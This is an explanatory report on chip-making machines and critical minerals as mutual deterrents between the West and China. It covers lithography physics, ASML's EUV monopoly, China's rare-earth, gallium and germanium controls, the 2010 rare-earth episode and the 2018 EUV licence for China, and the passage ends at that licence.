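# Chip-making machines and critical minerals as mutual deterrents between the West and China

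## What each side controls and how it could deter

Only a handful of firms, in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, know how to build the machines needed to make advanced computer chips. China produces nearly all of the world's gallium, refines most of its rare earths and makes more germanium than any other country. Manufacturers of radar, fibre-optic cable and electric motors need those materials. Each side therefore holds something that the other would struggle to replace. The Netherlands has kept the most advanced machines out of China since 2019, under American pressure, and China began to restrict its gallium and germanium exports in 2023. How far the fear of further cuts restrains either government depends partly on politics. A threat to withhold a machine or a metal also weakens as the other side learns to make its own or do without.

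### How a factory patterns a chip

A chip begins as a small rectangle on a wafer, a polished disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. The factory builds up transistors (tiny switches) and the wiring between them one layer at a time. It coats the wafer with resist, a light-sensitive film. A lithography machine then uses light and a mask, a plate carrying one layer's pattern, to project that pattern onto the resist at a quarter of its size. The light changes the resist chemically, so a developing liquid washes away some areas and leaves others. Reactive gases etch the uncovered material. The factory then strips off the remaining resist, adds the next material and starts again. An advanced chip needs dozens of such layers, and each must line up with the one beneath it to within a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Engineers call this accuracy overlay. Poor overlay lowers the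 yield, the share of chips on the wafer that work.

Finer patterns matter a great deal for the processors that train and run AI systems. These processors do enormous numbers of multiplications in parallel, so their speed depends heavily on how many transistors they can use at once. Designers have little room to make the chips bigger, because a standard lithography machine exposes a field of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, and the largest AI processors nearly fill it. Finer patterns fit more transistors into the same field, and smaller transistors generally use less electricity per operation. A country limited to coarser patterns can still build AI processors, but it will need more silicon and more power for the same amount of computing. The trade names of chip generations, such as "7 nm", have long been labels rather than measurements.

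### The resolution formula

One equation governs how fine a pattern a lithography machine can print in a single exposure:

half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a dense row of lines and gaps, or roughly the width of one line. The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the optics can focus onto the wafer. The factor k₁ covers everything else, including the angle of the illumination, the design of the mask and the quality of the resist. For a single exposure, k₁ cannot physically go below 0.25, and factories operate somewhat above that limit.

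Immersion DUV machines use deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres and hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer. In air the numerical aperture cannot exceed 1, and the water raises it to 1.35. The theoretical minimum half-pitch is therefore 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. Actual machines print a half-pitch of about 38 nanometres, which corresponds to a k₁ of 0.27 rather than the theoretical 0.25.

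EUV machines use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, made by firing a laser at droplets of tin. The standard model has a numerical aperture of only 0.33, because EUV optics have to use mirrors in a vacuum. Dividing the wavelength by the aperture gives 41 nanometres. The theoretical limit is a quarter of that, about 10 nanometres, and in practice the machines reach about 13, with a k₁ of 0.32. EUV therefore prints lines roughly three times finer than immersion DUV does, and can in principle fit more than eight times as many features into the same area.

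The gap between finished chips is much smaller than that, because the formula limits a single exposure and a factory can use several. In multiple patterning, the factory builds one fine layer from two or more coarser exposures or etching steps. This takes more time and materials, and overlay errors accumulate from step to step. Because immersion machines can make finer layers this way, they are almost as contested as EUV machines. Nanoimprint avoids the formula altogether by pressing a mould into liquid resist instead of projecting an image of the circuit.

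The Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer of EUV machines (Casteels, 2026, *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*). Much of what goes into them comes from outside the Netherlands. Zeiss in Germany supplies the optics, an ASML division in San Diego builds the light source, and other precision parts come from the United States, Japan and Taiwan. Outside China, only ASML and Nikon of Japan make immersion DUV machines. American and Japanese firms also lead in the tools that deposit, etch and inspect a chip's layers.

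### The minerals

Gallium and germanium are minor metals that companies recover as by-products, gallium mainly from aluminium ore and germanium from zinc ores and coal. The rare earths are 17 elements with very similar chemistry. The International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* describes how they reach the market. Miners concentrate the ore, refiners separate the mixture into individual oxides, and other plants turn the oxides into metals, alloys and finally permanent magnets, which account for about 95% of rare-earth consumption by value. The strongest magnets contain neodymium and praseodymium. Small additions of dysprosium and terbium, two of the scarcer heavy rare earths, keep these magnets working when hot.

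Estimates of China's share of output come mainly from the US Geological Survey and the IEA, which do not always count the same thing. The survey's *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026) gives China 99% of the world's primary production, meaning new, unrefined metal, in 2025. Its *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026) estimates that China mined 270,000 of the world's 390,000 tonnes of rare earths, or 69%. *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, gives a lower mining share of 59%, taken from the IEA's latest annual outlook. Much of the gap is probably due to coverage, as the IEA's similar figure for 2024 counted only the elements that go into magnets. For refining, the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) puts the leading supplier's share at 85% in 2025, down from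 over 90% two years earlier.

The germanium data are the weakest. In *Germanium*, Tolcin (2026) calls China the leading producer but gives no share, because most producers do not publish their output. The table's 60% figure comes from a trade-press article, *China's germanium, gallium ban could cost the US $3.4 billion*, and is best read as a rough guide.

| Material | Main civilian use | Main military use | China's latest share |
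|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium, a soft metal | Chips for telecommunications, and LEDs | Radar and other military electronics | 99% of primary production in 2025, according to Schnebele |
| Germanium, a brittle semi-metal | Glass for optical fibre | Infrared lenses | About 60% of supply, according to the trade press |
| Rare earths, a family of 17 metals | Magnets for electric-car motors and wind turbines | Magnets for fighter aircraft and drones | Mining 69% in 2025, according to Johnston; refining 85% in 2025 and sintered magnets (pressed and baked from powder) 94% in 2024, according to the IEA |

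China's control of the rare-earth supply chain increases from the mine to the finished magnet. The United States was a net exporter of rare-earth concentrate in 2025, yet it relied on imports for 67% of the refined compounds and metals it used. Its dependence is greater for the heavy elements. Johnston (2026) found in *Rare Earths (Heavy)* that all US imports of terbium compounds and metals from 2021 to 2024 came from China, and that no American company produced heavy rare earths at a sustained commercial scale in 2025.

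Trade statistics can understate this dependence. Only 18% of American gallium metal imports in 2021–24 came directly from China, and more came from Canada and from Japan. But China makes almost all primary gallium, so much of the Canadian and Japanese metal presumably came from Chinese metal or scrap from it.

The trade itself is tiny, with American imports of gallium metal worth about $15 million in 2025. Losing them would do far more damage than that, though estimates of how much vary with the method. Nassar, Shojaeddini and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying potential effects of China’s gallium and germanium export restrictions*, estimated that losing both metals at once would lower US gross domestic product by $3.4 billion, within a range of $1.7 billion to $9.0 billion. That is around a hundredth of one percent of the American economy. For rare earths, the IEA estimates that full enforcement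 of the controls China announced in October 2025 would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because the first is a modelled fall in national output, while the second adds up the value of the goods that contain the materials and so counts the full value of a car that lacks only its magnets. The rare-earth threat is still plainly the larger one, and Chinese officials would have reason to see it that way too.

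### Chokepoints and licences

A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can cut others off. EUV lithography is the clearest case, and primary gallium comes close. That control may lie with a government other than the supplier's own. Under its foreign direct product rule, the United States claims the power to license goods made abroad if they rely on American technology, and ASML's machines contain a good deal of it. Casteels concludes that the United States is the country best able to put pressure on ASML, with the Netherlands a distant second.

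Governments usually use a chokepoint through export licences, which a seller must obtain for each sale. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) issues its licences through a process that Reuters' *China's export controls are curbing critical mineral shipments to the world* (2025) described as opaque. Licensing suits coercion well because officials can tighten or loosen it without a new law. They can leave applications pending, approve one buyer and refuse another, or grant a favoured exporter a general licence that covers many shipments. For example, China's rare-earth exports fell sharply in spring 2025 after it imposed controls that April, then recovered once officials began granting licences, even though the controls were never repealed.

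### Denial, deterrence and compellence

The same kind of export ban can serve different purposes. Denial means withholding a good to keep the other side from gaining a capability, whatever it does in return. Deterrence means threatening harm to keep the other side from acting. Compellence, a word that the American strategist Thomas Schelling coined in the 1960s, means threatening or inflicting harm to make the other side undo or change what it is already doing.

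The Dutch decision on EUV is a case of denial. In 2019 the government withdrew ASML's licence to export its most advanced machines to China. Neither it nor the US government named anything China could do to get the machines, because the purpose was to keep them out of China. The policy succeeds as long as China can neither obtain the machines nor build its own. Because no concession would get China the machines, the policy gives it no incentive to change its behaviour in other matters and a strong incentive to develop a substitute.

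China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony (a metal used in ammunition and night-vision equipment) to the United States now works as a threat. MOFCOM imposed it in December 2024 in retaliation for American chip controls and suspended it in November 2025 as part of a trade truce. On 24 November 2026 the ministry extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, as The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reported. American buyers can meanwhile apply for the metals, but the ban could return if the truce broke down. Unlike denial, such a threat works only if the other side believes that its own misbehaviour would bring back the ban and that the ban would otherwise stay suspended.

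A government can also use a ban already in force for compellence, by offering to lift it in exchange for a concession. According to the Straits Times, China used its 2025 export controls this way, and they helped push the US government to back down in that year's trade war.

These cases differ in whether the government would trade the measure away, which outsiders often have to guess. Governments also change their minds. American controls on AI chips began as denial, but the US government later let the chip designer Nvidia sell China a weakened processor, the H20, in return for 15% of the revenue. *Hall of Mirrors*, from the Egmont Institute, a Belgian foreign-policy think tank, interprets that deal as a sign that American technology policy had become openly transactional. Once a government shows that it will trade away a denial measure, the other side has a reason to bargain over it, and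 perhaps to make threats over it as well.

### When dependence gives power

The best-known account of how states use chokepoints is "Weaponized Interdependence", a 2019 article by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. They argued that many global networks grow around a few hubs, whereas writers on globalisation had often assumed that dense trade and financial links would spread power around. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut an adversary off, which they called the "chokepoint effect", and can watch what flows through the hub and learn from it, which they called the "panopticon effect". To do either, the state also needs domestic laws and agencies capable of using the hub. Their main cases were the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments.

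China lacked much of this legal machinery for export controls until recently. Its Export Control Law dates from October 2020, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025) traces how Chinese officials studied American practice and built a similar system, including powers over re-exports from third countries. The paper also describes the early licensing rules for gallium, germanium and graphite as "mapping tools" that showed officials where exports went and which industries felt the restrictions. This is the panopticon effect in minerals, since licence applicants must tell the ministry what they are selling and to whom.

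A large market share gives a supplier little power over buyers who can switch quickly, even if they buy everything from it today. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman examined how Nazi Germany had made the small states of south-eastern Europe dependent on its market. He argued that Germany's power came from its ability to interrupt the trade, and that this power depended on how much the other country gained from the trade and how long and painful it would be to replace.

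On that measure, both sides hold real power for now. Only ASML sells EUV machines. New rare-earth mines outside China take about eight years on average to develop, according to the IEA's *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025), and refining and magnet-making lag behind mining. Higher prices do little to increase the supply of gallium and germanium because they are by-products, and an aluminium refinery does not expand just to produce more gallium.

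Using this leverage also tends to weaken it. Carnegie Endowment researchers argue that each Chinese restriction gives other countries a reason to accept higher costs now so they can buy elsewhere later, which shrinks China's leverage and could eventually eliminate it. Western controls have a similar effect, because they have given Chinese toolmakers a protected home market for machines that Chinese chipmakers might otherwise have bought abroad. A threat keeps its value longest if nobody carries it out, but a government that expects its advantage to fade may prefer to use it early. The Egmont Institute saw this calculation behind the timing of China's October 2025 rare-earth controls, which came when Western governments were only starting to pay for their own refineries.

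## 2010 to 2015: the first rare-earth cut-off

China first appeared to use its rare-earth monopoly against another country in September 2010. At the time, it produced about 97% of the world's rare earths, and Japan bought more than half of its exports. China had already ended export rebates in 2005, added export duties in 2007 and lowered its export quotas every year. In July 2010 it cut the quota for the rest of the year by 72%, which reduced the annual total by almost 40% (Vekasi 2018, *Politics, markets, and rare commodities*). The quota applied to every foreign buyer, so its effects are hard to separate from those of any measures China aimed at Japan that autumn.

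### The collision and the halt

On 7 September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with two Japanese coast guard vessels near the Senkaku islands, which Japan administers and China claims as the Diaoyu. Japan detained the captain and extended his detention on 19 September. China responded by suspending ministerial exchanges, detaining four Japanese citizens and excluding Japanese companies from public contracts. From 21 September, Japanese companies reported that rare-earth shipments had stopped, according to a reconstruction in *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions* by Wang, Cook and Teixeira. Japan freed the captain without charge on 25 September.

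Chinese customs cleared some shipments a few days after his release, but delays continued into November. Jongryn Mo wrote in an op-ed for the Wall Street Journal Asia that China extended the halt to the United States and Europe on 18 October, three days after Washington opened an investigation into China's rare-earth policy. He wrote that the halt ended on 28 October for those buyers and on 18 November for Japan. Global Trade Alert, a database of trade measures, gives an end date of 20 November, while Carnegie Council's *Rare Earths Diplomacy* (2010) reported on 12 November that shipments to all three had already resumed. The dates differ because China never announced a halt. Premier Wen Jiabao denied on 8 October that China had obstructed the trade, and the commerce minister, Chen Deming, had earlier suggested that exporters might be holding back out of patriotism.

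The halt was at most a narrow success as compellence. Japan gave up the captain within four days, long before a factory with any stocks would have run short, so the pressure must have come from the prospect of a shortage. Nobody can say how much that prospect added to the pressure from the detentions and the other sanctions. China gained nothing on the islands, which the Japanese government effectively nationalised in 2012. Continuing to hold back shipments after the captain's release made little sense as compellence, because Japan had already complied. The shrinking quota better explains that part of the disruption, since only 3,000 to 4,000 tonnes of it remained by the time shipments resumed, according to Mo.

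### Did China single out Japan?

The best evidence for a targeted embargo comes from the companies involved. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) surveyed 152 firms, and 66 replied. All 31 that traded in rare earths reported difficulties. Some faced new paperwork they could not complete, while others had consignments refused or stopped at Chinese customs. Wang and colleagues report that a manufacturing executive in China told the newspaper Asahi that customs officials had ordered exports to stop until the 29th. Traders did not expect exporters to exhaust the quota before late October, and even producers with plenty of quota left were not shipping in September. However, firms in difficulty had more reason to reply to the survey, and Vekasi notes that Japanese companies and officials had an incentive to exaggerate.

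Sceptics rely on customs data. *What exactly is the panic in Critical Minerals about?* (Parsons, de Vanssay and Zhang, 2026) cites an early analysis of Japanese import statistics that found no dramatic change. It also cites a 2023 study by Evenett and Fritz, which used detailed trade data to test whether China had selectively disrupted rare-earth shipments to the G7 countries and Australia between 2010 and 2019. That study found the largest monthly declines in shipments to Australia, not Japan. Parsons and colleagues think China was acting like a cartel, restricting supply to raise prices, a policy that began well before the collision.

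Wang and colleagues object that such data are too coarse to settle the matter. Monthly totals combine cheap cerium with small quantities of valuable heavy rare earths, so a stoppage in the heavy elements may not be visible among thousands of tonnes of light ones. Figures by value can hide a fall in tonnage when prices are rising, and extra supplies from elsewhere can hide a fall in shipments from China. The Evenett and Fritz ranking also covers ten years, so it is good evidence that Japan was not China's regular target over the decade but weaker evidence about a few weeks in 2010.

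The testimony makes a short, unofficial stoppage very likely, but it is less certain who ordered it. Japanese officials later told researchers that they had understood it as an order from China's central government, but no document has confirmed this. If the stoppage was too small to show up in monthly statistics, it is very unlikely to have caused the shortage that followed. The quota explains the shortage much better.

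### The price spike

Rare-earth prices rose from 2010 and peaked in the second half of 2011. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) puts the increase at from ten times for terbium and europium to 45 times for cerium. The 1974 oil shock raised oil prices by about 300%. Human Progress, a website that publishes data on living standards, gives cerium's price as $4.15 a kilogram in January 2010 and $150.55 in July 2011.

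Cerium's price rose the most even though it is among the most abundant rare earths, probably partly because of the quota. The quota limited tonnes, so exporters preferred to fill it with expensive elements. If the right to export one kilogram was worth $100, adding that would raise the price of a $4 element 26-fold but the price of a $500 element by only a fifth. Terbium was already expensive, so scarcity and panic buying must also have contributed to its tenfold rise.

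Prices then fell for several years, although the quotas lasted until 2015. Chinese companies were partly responsible for the fall. *Rare earths and China's self-correcting folly* (Beattie, 2015) describes how they evaded the quotas with the tricks they already used to get around foreign trade barriers. Meanwhile, foreign buyers were learning to use less.

### How buyers adapted

Japan's rare-earth imports had fallen by October 2012, according to customs data (Seaman 2012). Some of the drop probably came from companies using up stocks, but some came from lasting changes in production. Makers of high-end glass, for example, replaced the cerium oxide in their polishing powders with other materials, including zirconium. As early as 2010, manufacturers including Toyota, Honda and Hitachi announced plans for products that used less rare-earth material or none. Private stockpiles did little to calm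 the market at first, because firms that held them feared running out and would not sell.

The Japanese government acted within weeks. Parsons and colleagues describe a fund of 100 billion yen, about $1.2 billion, to reduce rare-earth use, develop alternatives, promote recycling, secure overseas supplies and build reserves. Most of the early projects aimed to cut demand. Of the 160 projects that qualified for METI subsidies, Vekasi counts 65 for using less rare earth or substituting other materials, 62 for recycling and seven for finding new suppliers.

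Japan's best-known investment abroad was in Lynas, an Australian company with a mine at Mount Weld. Japan put $250 million into it in 2011, according to *China's Rare Earth Campaign Against Japan*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Japanese state finance for such projects usually reserves part of the output for Japanese companies. Lynas began producing light rare-earth oxides at its Malaysian plant in 2013, when prices were already well below their peak, and Japanese money probably helped it survive the slump. Its American rival Molycorp reopened the Mountain Pass mine in California but soon went bankrupt in the same slump. The mine restarted in 2018 under new owners, with a Chinese rare-earth company holding a non-voting minority stake.

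Estimates of how much this reduced Japan's dependence on China vary with the measure used. Vekasi puts China's share of Japanese rare-earth imports, by weight, at over 90% between 2005 and 2010 and around 60% in early 2018. Seaman counts only direct imports and gives a lower starting point of 82% in 2010. CSIS gives 63% for 2024, but only for rare-earth metals. Japan's Institute of Energy Economics estimates that the share had risen to around 70% by the end of 2025. *Lessons from Japan's efforts to wean itself off Chinese rare earths* attributes the rise to demand growing faster than Japan's new supply.

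Import shares also don't account for changes in total use or for Chinese material that arrives through other countries. Japan now uses about half as many rare earths as in 2010, according to a 2023 account that Parsons and colleagues quote. If China supplies 60% of that smaller total, Japan buys only about a third as much Chinese material as before. But some of what Japan imports from Vietnam came from Chinese mines. Parsons and colleagues cite two recent studies that analyzed the data differently and found little fall in dependence.

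### What economists have measured

Vekasi tested whether the political shock changed Japan's buying or whether quotas and prices would have changed it anyway. She used monthly trade data from 2005 to 2014 and measured diversification as one minus the sum of each supplier's squared share of imports. A country scores zero if it buys everything from one supplier and about 0.2 if it buys 90% from one. Japan's score rose from about 0.2 before the crisis to about 0.6. The American score also rose, but fell back to around 0.4 by 2013–14. In her statistical model, quotas and relative prices alone could not explain Japan's shift. She concludes that coercion drove it, because the United States faced a similar market without the coercion and diversified less. The comparison is suggestive, but Japan also used far more rare earths and so had more to lose.

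Alfaro and colleagues looked instead at the industries that use rare earths. They measured each manufacturing industry's exposure by how heavily it relied on these elements and how hard each element was to replace. They then compared more and less exposed industries before and after 2010, using patents and the exports of 50 large economies. Outside China, patents for using rare earths more efficiently, or for replacing them, surged in the exposed industries. Their exports also grew faster. An industry one standard deviation more exposed than average gained an extra 0.35 percentage points of annual export growth between 2010 and 2018, or roughly 3% in total. The effect was largest in Europe and Japan, and similar industries in China did not see this gain.

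Rare earths are hard to replace with labour or other inputs, so when their price jumps, they take up a larger share of costs and inventing ways to use less of them becomes more profitable. In Alfaro and colleagues' model, this innovation offsets almost all of the loss that China's export restrictions cause other countries. But if technology is held fixed, the restrictions cause considerable losses abroad and large gains for China. The fixed-technology result matters more at first for a government facing a threat, because new designs take years to reach the factory.

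The study measures the combined effect of quotas, duties and the reported halt, so it cannot show what an embargo alone would do. It also provides little evidence on the scarcest elements. The estimates of rare-earth use cover five elements, of which only dysprosium is heavy, and leave out terbium, whose high price made the figures too uncertain.

### The WTO ruling and the end of the quotas

Physics Today's *Trade officials consider how to react to China's rare earth policy* (2010) noted that China had neither acknowledged nor documented the unofficial halt. This made the halt difficult to challenge at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The quotas, however, were public, and in March 2012 the United States, joined by Japan and the European Union, brought a case against them and China's other export restrictions. China argued that it was conserving an exhaustible natural resource, which WTO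 rules can permit. The panel rejected that defence in 2014, finding that the quotas served industrial policy.

China abolished the quotas in 2015 and replaced its export taxes with a tax on the value of what its mines produced. Beattie attributes the failure of China's attempt to corner the trade more to the market than to the ruling. The timing supports him, because prices had been falling since late 2011. China still required export licences after 2015, and it turned to licensing again in April 2025.

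### The lesson drawn from 2010

By 2015 the episode had become a standard example of a trade weapon that loses its force when used. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Rare Earth Elements and National Security* (2014) argued that market forces had quickly corrected the vulnerability, without much help from policy. *Market structure and economic sanctions* (Gholz and Hughes, 2021) later used the case to show that estimates of the cost of sanctions are wrong when they ignore how a market adjusts. The market argument is convincing for the price spike, since prices were falling before Lynas's Malaysian plant had produced anything. Government money mattered more afterwards, when it helped keep a large producer outside China in business.

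The lesson rested on conditions quite specific to 2010. The order to stop shipments, if there was one, was informal and brief, and officials had to deny it while enforcing it. Smugglers got around the declared quotas because they could buy from thousands of mines, many of them illegal. Beijing responded by closing illegal mines and merging the rest into six state-owned groups. Florence Yang, a political scientist at National Chengchi University in Taiwan, argues that Beijing's failure to control prices led it to tighten its hold on the industry after 2010. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a 2016 national plan classed rare earths, gallium and germanium among the "advantageous minerals" of which China had a surplus.

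The quickest cuts in rare-earth use came from applications such as glass polishing, where a substitute was available. Motors are harder to change because replacing their rare-earth magnets with ferrite, a cheaper iron-based material, makes them about 30% heavier. Lynas's first output in Malaysia was light rare earths, while heavy rare-earth refining and most magnet-making stayed in China. *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains* (Sanderson, 2026) finds that other countries lost expertise in making alloys, processing powders and sintering magnets at scale. Over 99% of heavy rare-earth refining still takes place in China, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *What are the implications of China's latest rare earth export restrictions*. Japan's magnet makers, including Shin-Etsu Chemical and TDK, therefore still depended on Chinese dysprosium and terbium when China tightened its export rules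 for Japan in January 2026.

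## To 2019: one supplier of EUV machines and a withheld licence

While Japan spent the 2010s looking for rare earths outside China, the world's leading chipmakers came to depend on one company in the Netherlands. ASML delivered its first pre-production EUV machine to Samsung in December 2010. By the end of 2019, phones with EUV-made chips were on sale, no other company sold EUV machines, and the Dutch government had let ASML's licence to ship one to China lapse. ASML has a monopoly mainly because the machine is so hard to build. For many years the hardest part was producing enough light.

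### From tin droplet to wafer

Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues (2017), in *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography*, explain how the light source works. A nozzle shoots droplets of molten tin, 20 to 30 micrometres across, through a vacuum chamber at 60 to 120 metres a second. A carbon dioxide laser hits each droplet twice. The first pulse spreads the droplet into a wider, thinner target, and the second turns it into a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost some of their electrons. Hofman (2022), in *Making EUV*, a history published by ASML, puts the plasma at 40 times the temperature of the sun's surface. The plasma emits strongly at wavelengths around 13.5 nanometres. The machines ASML was delivering in 2017 repeated the process 50,000 times a second.

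A large bowl-shaped mirror called the collector gathers the light. Its surface follows an ellipse, so light from the plasma at one focus converges at the other. There it passes through a small opening into the scanner, the part of the machine that prints the wafer. Engineers call this opening the intermediate focus and normally measure source power there.

Each blast also throws tin at the collector mirror. Hydrogen flowing through the chamber slows the fast tin ions and reacts with tin on the mirror to form a gas, which pumps remove, but this protects the mirror only partly. Fomenkov and colleagues reported collectors lasting more than 100 billion pulses, about 23 days of continuous firing. The industry's target for such parts was 30,000 hours, or more than three years.

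The scanner needs its vacuum and mirrors because air and glass, like almost everything else, absorb EUV light. A single polished surface would reflect very little of it, so each mirror carries many alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick. Every boundary reflects a little light, and the layers are spaced so that the reflections reinforce one another and add up to about 70% of the incoming light. The mirrors work only in a band about 2% wide around 13.5 nanometres, and the rest of the plasma's light is useless or harmful.

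Four mirrors, called the illuminator, direct the light onto the mask as a narrow strip. The mask is a multilayer mirror too, with an absorbing material covering the areas that should stay dark. The light strikes it at a slight angle so that the reflected beam does not overlap the incoming one. Six more mirrors shrink the pattern to a quarter of its size and focus it on the wafer. The strip covers only part of the pattern at a time, so stages move the mask and wafer in opposite directions, the mask four times as fast. The two must stay synchronised to within about a nanometre.

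### How much light reaches the wafer

Between the intermediate focus and the wafer, the light bounces off four illuminator mirrors, the mask and six projection mirrors. If each of the eleven surfaces reflects 70%, the share that arrives is

0.70¹¹ ≈ 0.02, or 2%

Slightly less reflective mirrors let much less light through the machine. Shintake (2024), in *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?*, assumes a reflectivity of 65%, and eleven such surfaces would pass only 0.9% of the light. A rival whose mirrors reflected five percentage points less of the light than ASML's would need a source more than twice as powerful to print at the same speed. Real losses are higher than this simple estimate, since 70% is a peak value and other parts of the machine also absorb light. Laser Focus World's *Multilayer mirrors enable next-generation EUV lithography* puts the share that gets through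 the whole optical system at less than 1%.

Output also depends on the dose, the energy that the resist needs per square centimetre, and on the time the machine spends moving and aligning wafers:

time per wafer = (dose × exposed area) / (source power × share of light that arrives) + overhead

In a test that ASML reported in 2016, a machine exposed 96 fields of 26 by 33 millimetres on each wafer at a dose of 20 millijoules per square centimetre. The fields add up to 824 square centimetres, slightly more than the area of the wafer, because some extend past its edge. Each wafer therefore needed about 16.5 joules, slightly too little to warm a teaspoon of water by one degree. The machine printed 85 wafers an hour with a 125-watt source, and a later model with a 250-watt source printed 125 an hour.

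Doubling the power halves the exposure time but doesn't change the overhead, so these two results are enough to calculate both. If the dose and overhead were the same in both machines, the 13.5 seconds saved is half the original exposure time, so the 125-watt machine spent about 27 seconds exposing each wafer and 15 seconds on everything else. Delivering 16.5 joules in 27 seconds takes 0.6 watts, about half a percent of the source's output, which fits the Laser Focus World estimate. The losses before the intermediate focus are larger. Fomenkov and colleagues needed more than 20 kilowatts of laser power for 200 watts of EUV light, and Shintake puts the electricity used to generate the light at about a megawatt, so about a millionth of that power reaches the wafer.

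A more sensitive resist would speed up the machine, as a brighter source would, but physics limits how sensitive the resist can be. An EUV photon carries 14 times as much energy as a photon from an immersion DUV machine, so the same dose contains one-fourteenth as many photons. With so few photons, random variation in where they land leaves some lines ragged and some contact holes closed. Shintake cites a requirement that fewer than three contacts in 100 billion fail. A higher dose makes failures rarer but slows the machine. At 30 millijoules instead of 20, the 250-watt machine would print about 100 wafers an hour instead of 125.

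### How the field narrowed to ASML

Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telecoms company NTT projected the first EUV images in the mid-1980s. His colleagues were sceptical when he presented them in 1986. American government laboratories then took up the idea. Intel's *Government-Industry Partnership To Develop Advanced Lithography Technology* (1997) announced a consortium with AMD and Motorola, soon known as EUV LLC, to develop the technology with three Department of Energy laboratories. Its members promised $250 million over three years, enough to cover the laboratories' full costs, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (1997). Other American companies could join for at least $5 million. *EUV LLC* (Gwyn and Wurm, 2008) records that the programme eventually ran for six years.

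ASML was not American, but in June 1999 it signed a contract to join EUV-LLC. It had formed a European consortium with Zeiss the year before, while Japan ran separate national programmes. ASML was also studying an alternative to EUV that wrote patterns with electron beams, according to Photonics Online's *ASML Joins EUV-LLC Team* (1999).

Two years later ASML bought Silicon Valley Group (SVG), the last major American lithography company, for $1.6 billion. National-security concerns held up the deal for several months, and the Bush administration approved it only after ASML agreed to sell SVG's Tinsley Labs unit. SemiWiki quotes SVG's former head as saying that Philips, ASML's owner, offered him ASML for $60 million in 1992, but he did not have the cash. American laboratories and firms had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on EUV research, but because the country no longer had a major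 lithography company, American officials later had to ask the Dutch government to stop a sale.

In August 2006 ASML shipped two demonstration EUV tools, one to a research institute in Albany, New York, and the other to imec, an institute in Leuven, Belgium. In 2008 the Albany team used its tool to make the first test chips with full-size EUV exposures. Factories needed far more light than these tools produced. The figures below come from WikiChip for the demonstration tools, Fomenkov and colleagues for 2011 and 2014, ASML's slides for 2016, and Bits&Chips' *ASML's road to 1000-watt EUV source power* for 2018.

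| Year | Machine | Source power | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Demonstration tools | 2 W | Research and test chips |
| 2011 | NXE:3100 | Up to 10 W | Early process development |
| 2014 | NXE:3300B | Over 40 W, later 80 to 100 W | Further process development |
| 2016 | NXE:3350B | 125 W | 85 wafers an hour |
| 2018 | NXE:3400B | About 250 W | 125 wafers an hour |

Some technical histories list source powers of 10 watts for the demonstration tools and 100 watts for the NXE:3100. Those look like design targets, since the NXE:3100 sources delivered only 10 watts at customers' sites. Published source powers for any new EUV machine need the same caution. Fomenkov and colleagues counted a power figure only if the source sustained it for at least an hour with a steady dose.

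ASML's engineers raised the power by changing how the laser hit the tin. In the NXE:3100, each droplet acted as a mirror that completed the laser's optical cavity, so the laser fired when a droplet arrived. This kept the timing simple, but it gave little control over the pulse and turned only about 0.8% of the laser energy into usable EUV light. They then switched to a small seed laser whose pulses pass through a chain of amplifiers, and added the pre-pulse. Conversion efficiency rose to about 2.5%. More powerful amplifiers and better-shaped targets brought it above 5%, and by early 2016 a modified source had run at 210 watts for an hour. *The secret of EUV generation* (Laser Focus World, 2017) reported that ASML had announced 250 watts that July.

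In 2012 three of ASML's customers, Intel, Samsung and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia and Apple, agreed to help fund its EUV research for five years and took stakes in the company. The next year ASML bought Cymer, the San Diego company developing its light source. The Zeiss subsidiary that makes the optics works exclusively with ASML, which owns 24.9% of it, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. ASML's contracts also bar its core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else. A competitor therefore cannot simply buy the best mirrors or light source, even if governments allow it.

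Nikon and Canon of Japan had long dominated lithography, and Nikon built an EUV test machine in 2008, but neither company turned the technology into a product. The AI Futures Project attributes this to the difficulty of getting from a working machine to one that prints wafers reliably and profitably, and argues that ASML survived more than a decade of losses on EUV only because its customers invested. Customer money is at best half of the explanation, because ASML had already delivered pre-production machines to chipmakers by 2012, and its investors were backing the company that was furthest ahead.

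Even ASML was years late. Jos Benschop, who began its EUV programme in 1997, once predicted volume production in 2006. Bits&Chips calls the weak light source by far the main reason for the delay. Samsung and TSMC judged the machines productive enough in 2018, although they were working only about 90% of the time. Samsung's Galaxy Note10 phones became the first products with EUV-made chips in 2019.

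### The licence for China

The dispute over China began just as EUV machines became useful. In April 2018 a Chinese customer ordered one costing about $150 million. ASML has never named the buyer, but Silicon UK's *US 'Pressured' Netherlands To Block China Chip Equipment Sale* cites a Nikkei report that it was SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. The Dutch government granted an export licence for the machine that year.

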